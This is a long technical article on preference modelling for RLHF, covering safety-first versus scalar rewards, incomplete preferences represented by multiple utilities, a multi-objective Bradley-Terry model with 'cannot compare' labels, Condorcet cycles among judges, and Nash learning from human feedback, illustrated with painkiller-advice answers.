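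If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and they aren't all equally good, each safe outcome has utility (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe one has (−1, 0). The average of the first number over a policy's answers is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. Let u′ be 4 for E and 2 for A. A policy that always gives A scores (0, 2). A policy that gives E except for one F in a million answers scores about (−0.000001, 4), which ranks lower because its first number is lower.

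A large penalty in a single score can't reproduce this. If F scores minus one million, the policy that usually gives E still averages about 3, which is more than the 2 from always giving A. It loses only when the chance of F exceeds about two in a million. Increasing the penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. A developer who knows the smallest risk that any available policy carries can choose a large enough penalty. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may suffice in a known and fixed environment. In their route-planning example, penalizing time in a danger zone leads to a short path through the zone, while giving safety absolute priority leads to a longer path around it.

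Under absolute priority, the second number would almost never affect the choice between language models. These models normally give every possible answer some probability, however small, so two models will almost never carry exactly the same risk. A developer who followed the rule would choose the model with the slightly lower risk even if it was useless. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives nobody can trade off may be less common in practice.

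### Do people reject every risk of disaster?

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* collects examples of gambles that many people feel no probability of success could justify. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a person with a very good life who could make it marginally better at some risk of death. Larry Temkin describes someone with a high income who could have one more dollar a year at some risk of having nothing.

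The usual reply is that people take such risks all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note may go back across the street for it, although a car could kill them. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz mention another reply in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), that a risk as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ may be worth taking even for a small improvement. Stefánsson doesn't think everyday behaviour settles the matter. It shows that people accept some risks, but not that refusing them would be irrational. The person crossing the street may also never have thought about the car.

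Stefánsson's own argument is a stronger objection to the safety-first view. Suppose a person would accept a small risk of losing a dollar a year for a good enough chance of gaining one, and that making the bad result of a gamble one dollar worse can always be offset by making it less likely. The argument starts with a gamble between gaining a dollar and losing a dollar that is exactly as good as the person's present income. Each step makes the loss a dollar bigger and reduces its probability to compensate, until the loss is the person's whole income. By transitivity, the last gamble is still as good as the present income, so the person would accept a risk of ruin for a chance of gaining one dollar.

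Avoiding this conclusion requires a threshold, a level of loss at which no reduction in probability can make up for the loss being one step worse. Stefánsson shows that a position with such a threshold is consistent, but he finds it too extreme to hold that no improvement could justify any risk of catastrophe.

Harm from bad medical advice also varies by degree, from an upset stomach to liver failure, so a developer who always put safety first would have to set a threshold. In ordinary cases, InstructGPT's evaluation instructions let a more helpful answer rank above a slightly less harmful one. Developers also release chatbots that they know will sometimes give dangerous answers. This behaviour is more consistent with giving safety a large finite weight than an infinite one, and a single number can represent a large finite weight.

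### Why ranking answers doesn't rank policies

Even if a judge satisfies all four axioms and ranks every answer, developers may still not know which policy the judge would prefer. In the earlier example, two sets of utilities gave the same order for E, A and B but opposite rankings of two policies. Drago and colleagues test whether the order alone is enough by keeping a running total of each policy's probabilities, from the best answer to the worst.

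| Policy | E | E or A | E, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E 50%, A 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| E 80%, B 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

One policy dominates another if its average utility is at least as high as the other's under every utility function that fits the order. Drago and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when none of its running totals is smaller than the other's. Here each policy has the larger running total in one column, so neither dominates.

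The test works because the difference between the two averages, first policy minus second, equals

(0.5 − 0.8)·(u(E) − u(A)) + (1 − 0.8)·(u(A) − u(B))

Each gap in utility between neighbouring answers is multiplied by the difference between the running totals at that point. The order of the answers makes both gaps positive but doesn't fix their sizes. If the differences between the totals all had the same sign, the order alone would determine which policy is better. Here the signs differ, and the second policy is better whenever the gap between A and B is less than 1.5 times the gap between E and A. The two sets of utilities disagreed because one made these gaps equal and the other made the gap between A and B twice as large.

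A third policy that gives E 80% of the time and A and B 10% each has totals of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so it dominates the second. A dominant policy gives the best answer at least as often as the policy it dominates, and the worst answer no more often. Checking the totals takes one pass through the list of answers, but the list of everything a language model could write is far too long to go through.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how much can be lost when preferences record only which answer is better, not by how much. In a simple example based on theirs, a model can't distinguish three kinds of prompt, so it has to use one style of answer for all of them. A direct style is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three kinds, an elaborate style 0, 0 and 1, and a careful style 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The careful style has the highest total, 2.3, compared with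 2 for the direct style and 1 for the elaborate style, although it isn't the best on any kind. If perfect judges compare each pair of styles on every kind of prompt, the direct style wins four comparisons, the careful style three and the elaborate style two. Earlier research found that standard RLHF chooses the option with the most wins in this count, which here is the direct style.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond RLHF. For any starting model and any method of training on error-free comparisons, some utility makes the result much worse than the best reachable model. The ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of ways of answering that the model has already learned. They expect the problem to affect reasoning most, because a model that checks its work does slightly worse on easy problems and much better on hard ones, and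 comparisons record which answer won but not by how much.

### Where the sizes of the reward gaps come from

In RLHF, labellers compare answers they would get for certain. The reward gaps between answers come from how often labellers choose each one, together with the Bradley-Terry assumption about their errors. These gaps are not guaranteed to match those in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which come from the risks a person would accept.

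Suppose 70% of judges choose answer E over A, and 70% choose A over B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives both pairs a reward gap of 0.85. Equal gaps imply that an even chance of E or B is exactly as good as A. With B's reward set to 0, a policy that gives E 80% of the time and B 20% averages 1.36, which beats the 1.27 of a policy that gives E and A equally often. But nobody asked the judges about such gambles. B leaves out the daily limit, so they might want a 95% chance of E, with B otherwise, before giving up A. A's utility would then be 0.95 on a scale from B at 0 to E at 1, and the gap between A and B would be 19 times the gap between E and A. The policy that never gives B would win by 0.975 to 0.8. The judges' votes on single answers could be identical in both cases.

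In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the votes split the same way in both comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same increase in reward.

The link between votes and the size of a preference also depends on the form of the judges' errors. If judges picked the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of how far apart the options were, the votes on every pair would split 90 to 10, and we couldn't infer size from them. Skalse and colleagues point out that choices between lotteries would determine the utility of every trajectory, up to the choice of zero and unit.

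There is still reason to think the gaps between scores are meaningful. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that if training learned them arbitrarily, RLHF would probably struggle to produce policies that work well in new situations. People find close choices harder, so vote shares should partly reflect strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum tried to find out how much of that strength vote shares miss. They asked five labellers, across more than 25,000 pairs of answers, how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They then changed DPO so that the gap between the answers' implicit scores had to match that amount.

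In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, counting ties as correct for both. Comparisons alone were therefore enough in most cases, but they did badly where the sizes of the preferences mattered.

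Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether ordinary training makes such trade-offs. They followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. When they trained full models on the price data, both methods gave the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. Weighted by price, the figures were 56.7% with prices and 52.8% without. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, as one would expect if training on prices gives less weight to minor improvements.

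Prices still don't measure attitude to risk, because the labellers stated only what they would pay for answers they were certain to get. Their prices match the theorem's utilities only if each extra dollar is worth the same to them, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. A labelling form could include direct questions about risk, such as a choice between A for certain and an 80% chance of E with a 20% chance of B. Whitfill and Slocum leave such questions to future work.

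## Incomparable options and how many utilities they need

A judge who finds answers A and D incomparable violates the completeness axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered this axiom perhaps the most questionable in utility theory. None of the axioms describes real people accurately, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoning. Someone can think carefully about two options, make no mistake, and still have no preference between them.

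Critics of incomplete preferences point out that such preferences can leave a person worse off. Suppose the judge has answer E, the improved version of A, and someone offers D in exchange. Neither is better, so the judge may accept. The judge may then swap D for A for the same reason, even though A is worse than E. The judge can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one already given up. This rule requires remembering earlier choices, but not ranking D against A or E.

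Experiments suggest that people who decline to choose are often responding to a real conflict between the options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) collects some of this evidence. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. In a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose, and incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard theory of rational choice.

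People can also decline to compare two options because the question is unclear or because they lack information. Bianconi, in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis from the same research group, gives the example of two chess games that start from different positions. The players faced different problems, so it may make no sense to ask who played better. A "cannot compare" label is evidence of conflicting objectives only if the developer can rule out these other explanations.

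### Representing a ranking with several utilities

Aumann's theory still used a single utility. It must be higher for the better of two ranked options, but it also assigns numbers to options the person hasn't ranked against each other, so the numbers don't show which pairs the person ranked. A scalar reward model has the same defect. A list of several utilities avoids it. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every utility gives it at least as high a value, and two options are incomparable when each has a higher value than the other on some utility. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) proved that such lists exist for preferences that are not too incomplete.

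For lotteries, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the counterpart of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in 2004. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness, there is a set U of utilities such that

L ≽ M exactly when the average of u under L is at least its average under M, for every u in U

If U contains only one utility, this is the original theorem.

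These utilities need not correspond to separate objectives. Suppose the judge is sure that a point of safety is worth at least one point of helpfulness and at most four, but can't be more precise. Two utilities represent this judge, helpfulness + safety and helpfulness + 4 × safety, and each uses an exchange rate that the judge hasn't ruled out. A scores 6 and 15, and D scores 5 and 17, so they are incomparable because each scores higher on one utility. If the judge later decides that a point of safety is worth at most 1.5 points of helpfulness, the second utility becomes helpfulness + 1.5 × safety. A then scores 6 and 7.5, and D scores 5 and 7, so the judge prefers A.

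The set U can contain redundant utilities. Adding helpfulness + 2 × safety to the original pair would not change the judge's preferences, because an option that scores higher at both ends of the range also scores higher at every rate in between. With three objectives, the acceptable weights form a region instead of a range. The judge's preferences over lotteries generally require one utility for each corner if the region is a polygon, and can require infinitely many if its edge is curved.

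Infinite sets also make the theory harder. In a correction with the same title as the original paper, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false in general. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions, such as expected utilities, define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

### The smallest number of utilities

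If the judge ranks only single answers, and not lotteries, the smallest number of utilities has an exact definition. In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues call a list of utilities u = (u₁, …, uₘ) compatible with a ranking when

x ≼ y exactly when uᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to m

A strict judge might rank one answer above another only if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and safety, and better on one. This relation is called Pareto dominance. The judge would rank B below A, A level with C, and both A and C below E, while D would be incomparable with all four. The two ratings are a compatible utility for this ranking, and so are many other pairs of numbers.

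To find the minimum, we can look at total rankings instead of numbers. A linear extension is a total ranking that keeps all of the judge's preferences and puts each incomparable pair in one order or the other. One linear extension alone would wrongly suggest that the judge had ranked every pair. A set of them reproduces the judge's ranking if every incomparable pair appears in both orders somewhere in the set. Treating A and C as one answer, these two rankings, written from worst to best, are enough:

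- D, B, A, E
- B, A, E, D

B is below A and A is below E in both rankings, so those preferences remain. D is at the bottom of one ranking and the top of the other, so it is incomparable with every other option.

The order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941, is the smallest number of total rankings that reproduces a partial ranking in this way. For the five answers it is two. Drago and colleagues prove that it is also the smallest number of compatible utilities. A developer can turn each total ranking into a utility by scoring every answer by its position. Conversely, sorting the answers by each utility, and breaking ties with the other utilities, gives one total ranking per utility. Fewer utilities than the order dimension would therefore give fewer rankings than the minimum, which is impossible.

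Calculating this minimum is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. A program can quickly check whether two rankings are enough, but nobody knows a fast way to check whether three are. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can even guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum for n answers, for any ε > 0. When ε is small, that factor is nearly n.

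Drago and colleagues therefore propose a fast method that may use more utilities than necessary. It first divides the answers into as few chains as possible, where each answer in a chain is better than the one before. The painkiller answers form two chains, one with B, A, E and the other with only D. For each chain, the method then builds a total ranking in which every answer in the chain beats all the answers it is incomparable with. Two incomparable answers can never be in the same chain, so each beats the other in its own chain's ranking. For the painkiller answers, this gives the two rankings listed above.

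The number of chains equals the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable answers, called the width of the ranking. The order dimension is never larger than the width, but it can be much smaller. If a judge finds ten answers all incomparable with one another, each answer is its own chain, so the method returns ten utilities when two would be enough. The developer can list the answers in any order and give them the scores (1, 10), (2, 9) and so on up to (10, 1). In any pair, one answer has the higher first score and the other has the higher second score. Two utilities built this way, a ranking and its reverse, are enough for any number of mutually incomparable answers.

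### Why the number doesn't count values

Other rankings need more than two utilities, even with only six answers. Suppose the judge wants an answer about the painkiller to include three facts: the usual dose, the daily limit and who should take less. One answer is at least as good as another if it contains every fact in the other. Three short answers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, give one fact each, in that order. Three longer answers, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each leave out the corresponding fact and give the other two. The answer a₁ gives only the dose, so it is worse than b₂ and b₃, which include the dose and another fact, and incomparable with b₁, which leaves the dose out. In general, aᵢ is worse than bⱼ exactly when i and j are different, and all other pairs are incomparable.

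This ranking needs three utilities. Since a₁ and b₁ are incomparable, at least one of the total rankings must put a₁ above b₁. The same applies to a₂ and b₂, and to a₃ and b₃. But no total ranking can do this for two pairs. If it put a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂, it would also have to put b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁, because the judge prefers those longer answers. That gives the cycle a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > b₂ > a₁. Three utilities are enough, because the developer can use one for each fact, scoring 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. Ten facts and twenty answers of the same kind would need ten utilities.

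The judge in this example arguably has only one value, that the answer should inform the user. The ranking still needs three utilities because the judge won't trade one fact for another. The judge with ten mutually incomparable answers might have ten conflicting values, yet two utilities would represent the ranking.

The minimum also depends on which answers are available. If the judge sees only the three short answers, two utilities are enough. Adding the longer ones raises the number to three, even though the judge still cares about the same things. The order dimension does provide a lower bound, because if it is three, the judge can't be applying Pareto dominance to only two criteria. But a developer can't infer from it how many values the judge has, or what they are.

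### When one policy is better than another

Incomparable answers also make it harder to compare policies, because the test that compares two policies' running totals of probability, from the best answer down, requires a complete ranking. For a partial ranking, Drago and colleagues define one policy as dominating another if, for every compatible list of utilities, its average is at least as high on every utility in the list. They prove that this is equivalent to passing the running-total test for every linear extension.

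Suppose one policy gives E two-thirds of the time and D a third of the time, and another always gives A. By the judge's ratings, the mixed policy averages 3 for helpfulness and 3.33 for safety. Always giving A scores 3 on both, so the mixed policy is equally helpful and safer. The ranking alone doesn't support preferring the mixed policy, because one linear extension puts D last, and a compatible utility could make D bad enough to outweigh any gain from E. The policy that always gives A doesn't dominate either, because it never gives E, which is better than A.

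Testing every linear extension quickly becomes impractical, because n answers can have up to n! of them. Ten mutually incomparable answers have about 3.6 million. Drago and colleagues have no fast method for the test and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. Bianconi cites this conjecture as a reason to learn numerical utilities instead of working with the ranking itself.

For a finite list of answers, the conjecture is wrong. A developer can assign each answer a number between 0 and 1, never giving a worse answer a higher number than a better one, and choose the numbers that minimize the first policy's average advantage over the second. The first policy dominates the second exactly when this minimum is zero rather than negative. Finding the minimum is a linear program with at most one constraint for each ranked pair, and standard algorithms solve such programs in time that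 grows polynomially with the number of answers. The better reason for using numbers is that a language model can write far too many answers for anyone to list.

### A model with four labels

In the 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues try to learn several utilities from comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, the judge gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they cannot be compared. The judge never rates the objectives separately or says how much each one matters.

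The model assumes that each answer has d utilities, one per objective. Let δ be the list of gaps between two answers, so that for A against D, with the ratings above, δ = (2, −1). Drago and colleagues set four requirements for the most likely label:

- If an answer is far ahead on every objective, it should be "better".
- If it is far behind on every objective, the other answer should be "better".
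- If all the gaps are zero, the label should be "equal".
- If it is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others, the label should be "cannot compare".

Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each label a score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Cannot compare | γ · √d · std(δ) + β |

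Each label's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β set how readily the judge marks ties and incomparable pairs. The standard deviation, std(δ), measures how much the gaps differ across objectives, and γ sets how strongly the judge responds to that difference. With two objectives, √d · std(δ) equals |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2.

With one objective and no "cannot compare" label, this becomes Davidson's model of ties. Removing the "equal" label as well gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

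Suppose d = 2, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first answer is two points ahead on one objective and two points behind on the other, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 4/√2, or 2.83. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, which add up to about 20.6, so the probability of "cannot compare" is 16.9/20.6, or 82%. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Gaps | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Cannot compare |
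|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (4, 0) | 28% | 1% | 6% | 65% |

The last row shows a flaw. An answer that is four points ahead on one objective and tied on the other is plainly better, but the most likely label is "cannot compare". This happens because the standard deviation is large whenever the gaps differ in size, even if they don't point in opposite directions. Reducing γ to 0.5 helps by raising the probability of "first is better" for (4, 0) to 56%, while "cannot compare" is still the most likely label for (2, −2), at 53%.

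Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, if γ is below about 0.71, the model always gives "better" a higher probability than "cannot compare" when one option dominates the other. With three objectives, γ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ both guarantees this and satisfies the original four requirements.

The row for (0, 0) is also odd, since it would apply to a judge comparing an answer with itself. Bianconi requires the label to be "equal" with certainty in that case. Here the probability of "equal" is only 35%, although a higher α and a lower β would bring it closer to 100%.

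### Why the loss cannot be convex

As with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, developers fit the utilities by minimising the negative log of each label's probability. In the ordinary model, this loss is a convex function of the gap between two scores, so the curve has no suboptimal local minima in which training could get stuck.

The loss for the "cannot compare" label has two separate low regions. In the example with γ = 1, it is 0.20 when the gaps are (2, −2) or (−2, 2), but 1.54 halfway between them, at (0, 0). The loss is therefore not convex, since a convex loss could not exceed 0.20 at the midpoint. There are two low regions because the label records that the answers conflict but not which answer wins on which objective.

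A different formula wouldn't solve this. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their four requirements has a convex loss for every label. Their proof uses gaps along the straight line from (−x, x) through (0, 0) to (x, −x), where x is very large.

1. "Cannot compare" is the most likely of four labels at both ends, so its probability there is above a quarter and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off in both directions must be flat. The probability of "cannot compare" is therefore the same all along the line. At the centre, "equal" has to be more likely than "cannot compare", so this constant probability is below a half.
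2. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as high there as at the centre, and "equal" would still beat "cannot compare".
3. At each end, the two "better" labels therefore share more than half of the probability. Neither can be as likely as "cannot compare", which is below a half, so both must stay above zero. Their losses then level off at both ends too, and their probabilities must also be constant.
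4. With the other three labels constant, "equal" is constant as well. It is zero at the ends, so it is zero at the centre, where it was supposed to be the most likely label.

Training can therefore settle on utilities that fit the labels worse than the best available ones. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error for utilities that are linear in known features of the trajectory. At the best solution, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. At a solution that is only locally best, the bound has an additional term proportional to how often the judge answers "cannot compare", and more data doesn't reduce that term. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a limited number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives remains an open problem.

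This matters less for language models than it may seem, because a reward model is a deep network whose loss is not convex in the network's weights even when every label is a simple preference. Developers already train such networks without a guarantee of finding the best solution. The ambiguity about which answer wins on which objective is more serious, because it remains even after perfect training with unlimited data.

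### What the labels can identify

In the model, the probabilities of the two "better" labels depend on the gaps only through their sum, apart from the shared divisor. When the judge does state a preference, the chance that it is for the first answer is

σ(δ₁ + … + δ_d)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the sum of the objectives as the score. For A against D the gaps add up to 1, so 73% of the stated preferences would favour A. A developer who discards the ties and incomparable pairs and fits a scalar reward model would therefore learn the sum. If the judge follows this model, the developer doesn't need those pairs to train a single policy that maximises the sum. But the pairs provide information about how the objectives conflict, which a developer needs in order to offer other trade-offs.

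Drago and colleagues prove that the labels always identify the sum if the comparisons are varied enough. The number of objectives determines how much more they identify.

With two objectives, the labels identify the objectives except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. The first ambiguity is harmless if someone can tell the objectives apart by inspecting the results. The scale is a bigger problem, because the model multiplies the difference between the gaps by γ, and the data determine only the product. For example, gaps of (2, −1) with γ = 0.1 produce the same label probabilities as gaps of (0.8, 0.2) with γ = 0.5, because both pairs sum to 1 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 × 0.6. In the first case A is better than D on one objective and worse on the other, while in the second A is better on both. No number of labels can distinguish these cases, even though both values of γ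 are within the range that handles dominance correctly.

The developer has to choose γ, and Drago and colleagues recommend a value at least as high as the judge's true one. Overestimating γ makes the conflict look smaller than it is. If the developer uses 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, training a policy on the learned helpfulness score alone is equivalent to weighting helpfulness at 60% and safety at 40%. The resulting policies are still optimal for some weighting of the true objectives, but the developer can't reach the policies that strongly favour one objective. Underestimating γ is worse, because some weightings of the learned scores then give a true objective a negative weight.

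With three or more objectives, the labels no longer identify the individual objectives. They determine the sum of the gaps and, up to scale, their standard deviation, but many sets of gaps share both. Gaps of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, 0, −1.73) both add up to zero and have the same standard deviation, so the labels can't distinguish an answer that wins on one objective and loses on two from one that wins on one, ties on one and loses on one. Rotating all the utilities around the line on which the objectives are equal leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so each learned objective may be a mixture of the real ones.

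This rotation does not affect a policy that maximises the sum. If a policy is trained with nearly equal weights, no other policy beats it on the true objectives. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues also bound how far policies trained with other weights can fall short, but the bound is vacuous for more than three. They suspect that four labels can never identify more than a few objectives.

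### A grid world and an artificial judge

Drago and colleagues illustrate these results on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner, takes 20 steps and has two objectives, reaching the bottom-right cell and staying near the top row. The agent can't be in both places at once, so many pairs of paths are incomparable. In each of ten runs, they generated 2,000 paths and collected labels for 5,000 pairs.

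The learned reward for reaching the target was almost exactly right, and the other reward correctly fell from the top row to the bottom. With a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles, the learned rewards mixed the objectives, as one would expect from a rotation. Part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for the top row was also positive at the target.

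The experiment shows that the mathematics works as described, but not that people behave this way. The judge was a program that drew its labels from the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model itself, and the researchers gave the learning algorithm the true value of γ. They didn't test human judges or language models.

The method also requires the developer to know the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because a developer can decide which criteria matter and tell the judges. They suggest that a developer who doesn't know the number could compare how well models with different numbers of objectives predict labels held back from training. The developer couldn't rely on the order dimension instead, since it is hard to compute and isn't a count of the judge's values.

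### Why forced choices hide incomparability

Most RLHF datasets couldn't support this method, because they contain no "cannot compare" labels. Bianconi points out that a single utility can represent the ranking when there are no incomparable pairs, so leaving these pairs out removes the evidence that a second utility is needed.

Forced choices can still produce patterns that look like incomparability. Suppose the votes split evenly between A and D and also between E and D, while nearly everyone prefers E to A. Giving each option a single score cannot fit these votes, because A and E would both have to score the same as D, and therefore the same as each other. Judges would produce these votes if they could not compare D with A or E and picked at random when forced to choose.

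But the vote totals would be the same if no judge found any pair incomparable and the judges instead disagreed with one another. If half the judges put safety first and always choose D, and the other half put helpfulness first and never choose it, the votes between D and each of the other options again split evenly. Both halves prefer E to A, because A is equally safe and less helpful.

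## Cycles and disagreement in human comparisons

Divided judges can also produce a cycle, in which most people prefer answer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. This can happen even if every judge is consistent. Suppose X is a two-sentence answer about the painkiller, Y is a compact table of doses, and Z is a page made up mostly of warnings. Three equally large groups of judges care about different things:

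| Group cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | X | Y | Z |
| Detail | Y | Z | X |
| Caution | Z | X | Y |

The brevity and caution groups prefer X to Y, the brevity and detail groups prefer Y to Z, and the detail and caution groups prefer Z to X. Each answer therefore beats the next by two to one. The cycle also occurs with unequal groups, as long as each has less than half of the judges. The paradox is named after the French mathematician Condorcet, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

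If a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. The best-fitting scores must predict the actual number of wins for each answer, and here every answer wins half of its comparisons. The model therefore predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although the true split is 67–33. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing, and collecting more comparisons doesn't lower it to the 0.64 that a model that predicted the true splits would reach.

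The scores also depend on how often the developer collects each pair. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons between X and Y as between each of the other pairs, X wins 56% of its comparisons, Z 50% and Y 44%. X then scores 0.13 higher than Z, although two-thirds of the judges prefer Z. With InstructGPT's penalty coefficient of 0.02 and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, this small gap is enough that the optimal policy would give X more than 99% of the time.

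### Why more scores are not enough

A developer could give each answer separate scores for brevity, detail and caution, and compare the answers by Pareto dominance. This can't reproduce the cycle either, because Pareto dominance is transitive however many scores there are. In the example, no answer dominates another, so every pair is incomparable, even though voters preferred one answer to the other by two to one in each pair.

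To get the cycle, the developer also has to change the rule for comparing scores, for example by preferring the answer that wins on more criteria. A single judge who used this rule would have cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that language models used as judges may have such preferences when answers differ a lot in style. It also suggests a simpler cause, which is that some answers are too close in quality for the judge to tell apart.

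Preferring whichever option is better on more criteria easily produces cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this rule to language models' results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. It found cycles in 51 subjects, but a subject counted if any set of three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result is weak evidence of how common cycles are within a subject.

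### Policies that no other policy beats

Developers can also give up scoring answers separately. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. One policy's win rate against another is the average of this probability when each policy supplies one of the answers. They look for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent:

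π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game between two players who each choose a policy. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) call this solution the "von Neumann winner". A solution always exists, and if one answer beats every other by a majority, always giving that answer is a solution.

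In the cycle above, a policy that always gives X loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives Z. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any policy that chooses among the three. Against the policy that always gives X, its win rate is 1/2 when it gives X, 1/3 when it gives Y and 2/3 when it gives Z, which averages to 1/2.

Suppose the brevity group grows to 40% of the judges and the others shrink to 30% each. With equal numbers of comparisons, X has the highest Bradley-Terry score, followed by Y and then Z, so maximising the score without a penalty means always giving X. The Nash policy gives X 40% of the time, Y 20% and Z 40%. Z has the lowest score, but 60% of judges prefer it to X. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash policy reflects a varied population better. The Nash policy also changes gradually as the groups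 grow or shrink, while the score-maximising policy can jump from one answer to another. But the Nash policy picks answers at random rather than matching them to users, so someone who wants brevity still gets the page of warnings 40% of the time.

To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues generate one answer from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the starting model. The first answer's reward is the probability that it beats the second, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a simplified setting, they prove that the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. With many older methods, the current policy can keep circling the equilibrium, so they guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model.

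Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 Large model as the judge. When the starting model had a weight of 0.125 in the opponent's mixture, the trained policy beat one trained with standard RLHF 59.8% of the time. Weights of 0.25 and 0.375 gave win rates of 51.9% and 56.1%. A policy trained only against itself won 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. They also didn't tune either method's settings.

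Nash learning still averages over people. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that this can make an answer that half the population loves and half hates look the same as one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this improved win rates on safety without a statistically significant loss in overall preference.

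Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that preparing for the strongest possible opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. To work out when the choice of method matters, they write the strength of preference between two answers as a difference between two scores plus a remainder that no scores can explain. If there is no remainder, their versions of Nash learning and RLHF give the same policy. If the remainder is small, the first step of Nash learning nearly matches RLHF, and most of the remainder's effect appears at the second step.

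### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build such a split into the reward model. Each answer gets a score r and a list of numbers v, and the strength of preference for y over y′ is

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ J v(y′)

The probability of preferring y is σ(s). The matrix J makes the last term of s change sign when the answers swap places. Without that term, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

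With two numbers per answer, v is a direction on a circle, and the last term is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two directions. In the example, X, Y and Z must be at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.69, the strength that corresponds to a two-to-one preference. The model predicts every vote correctly even if all three answers have the same r. It also processes each answer only once, whereas a preference model that reads two answers together has to run on every pair.

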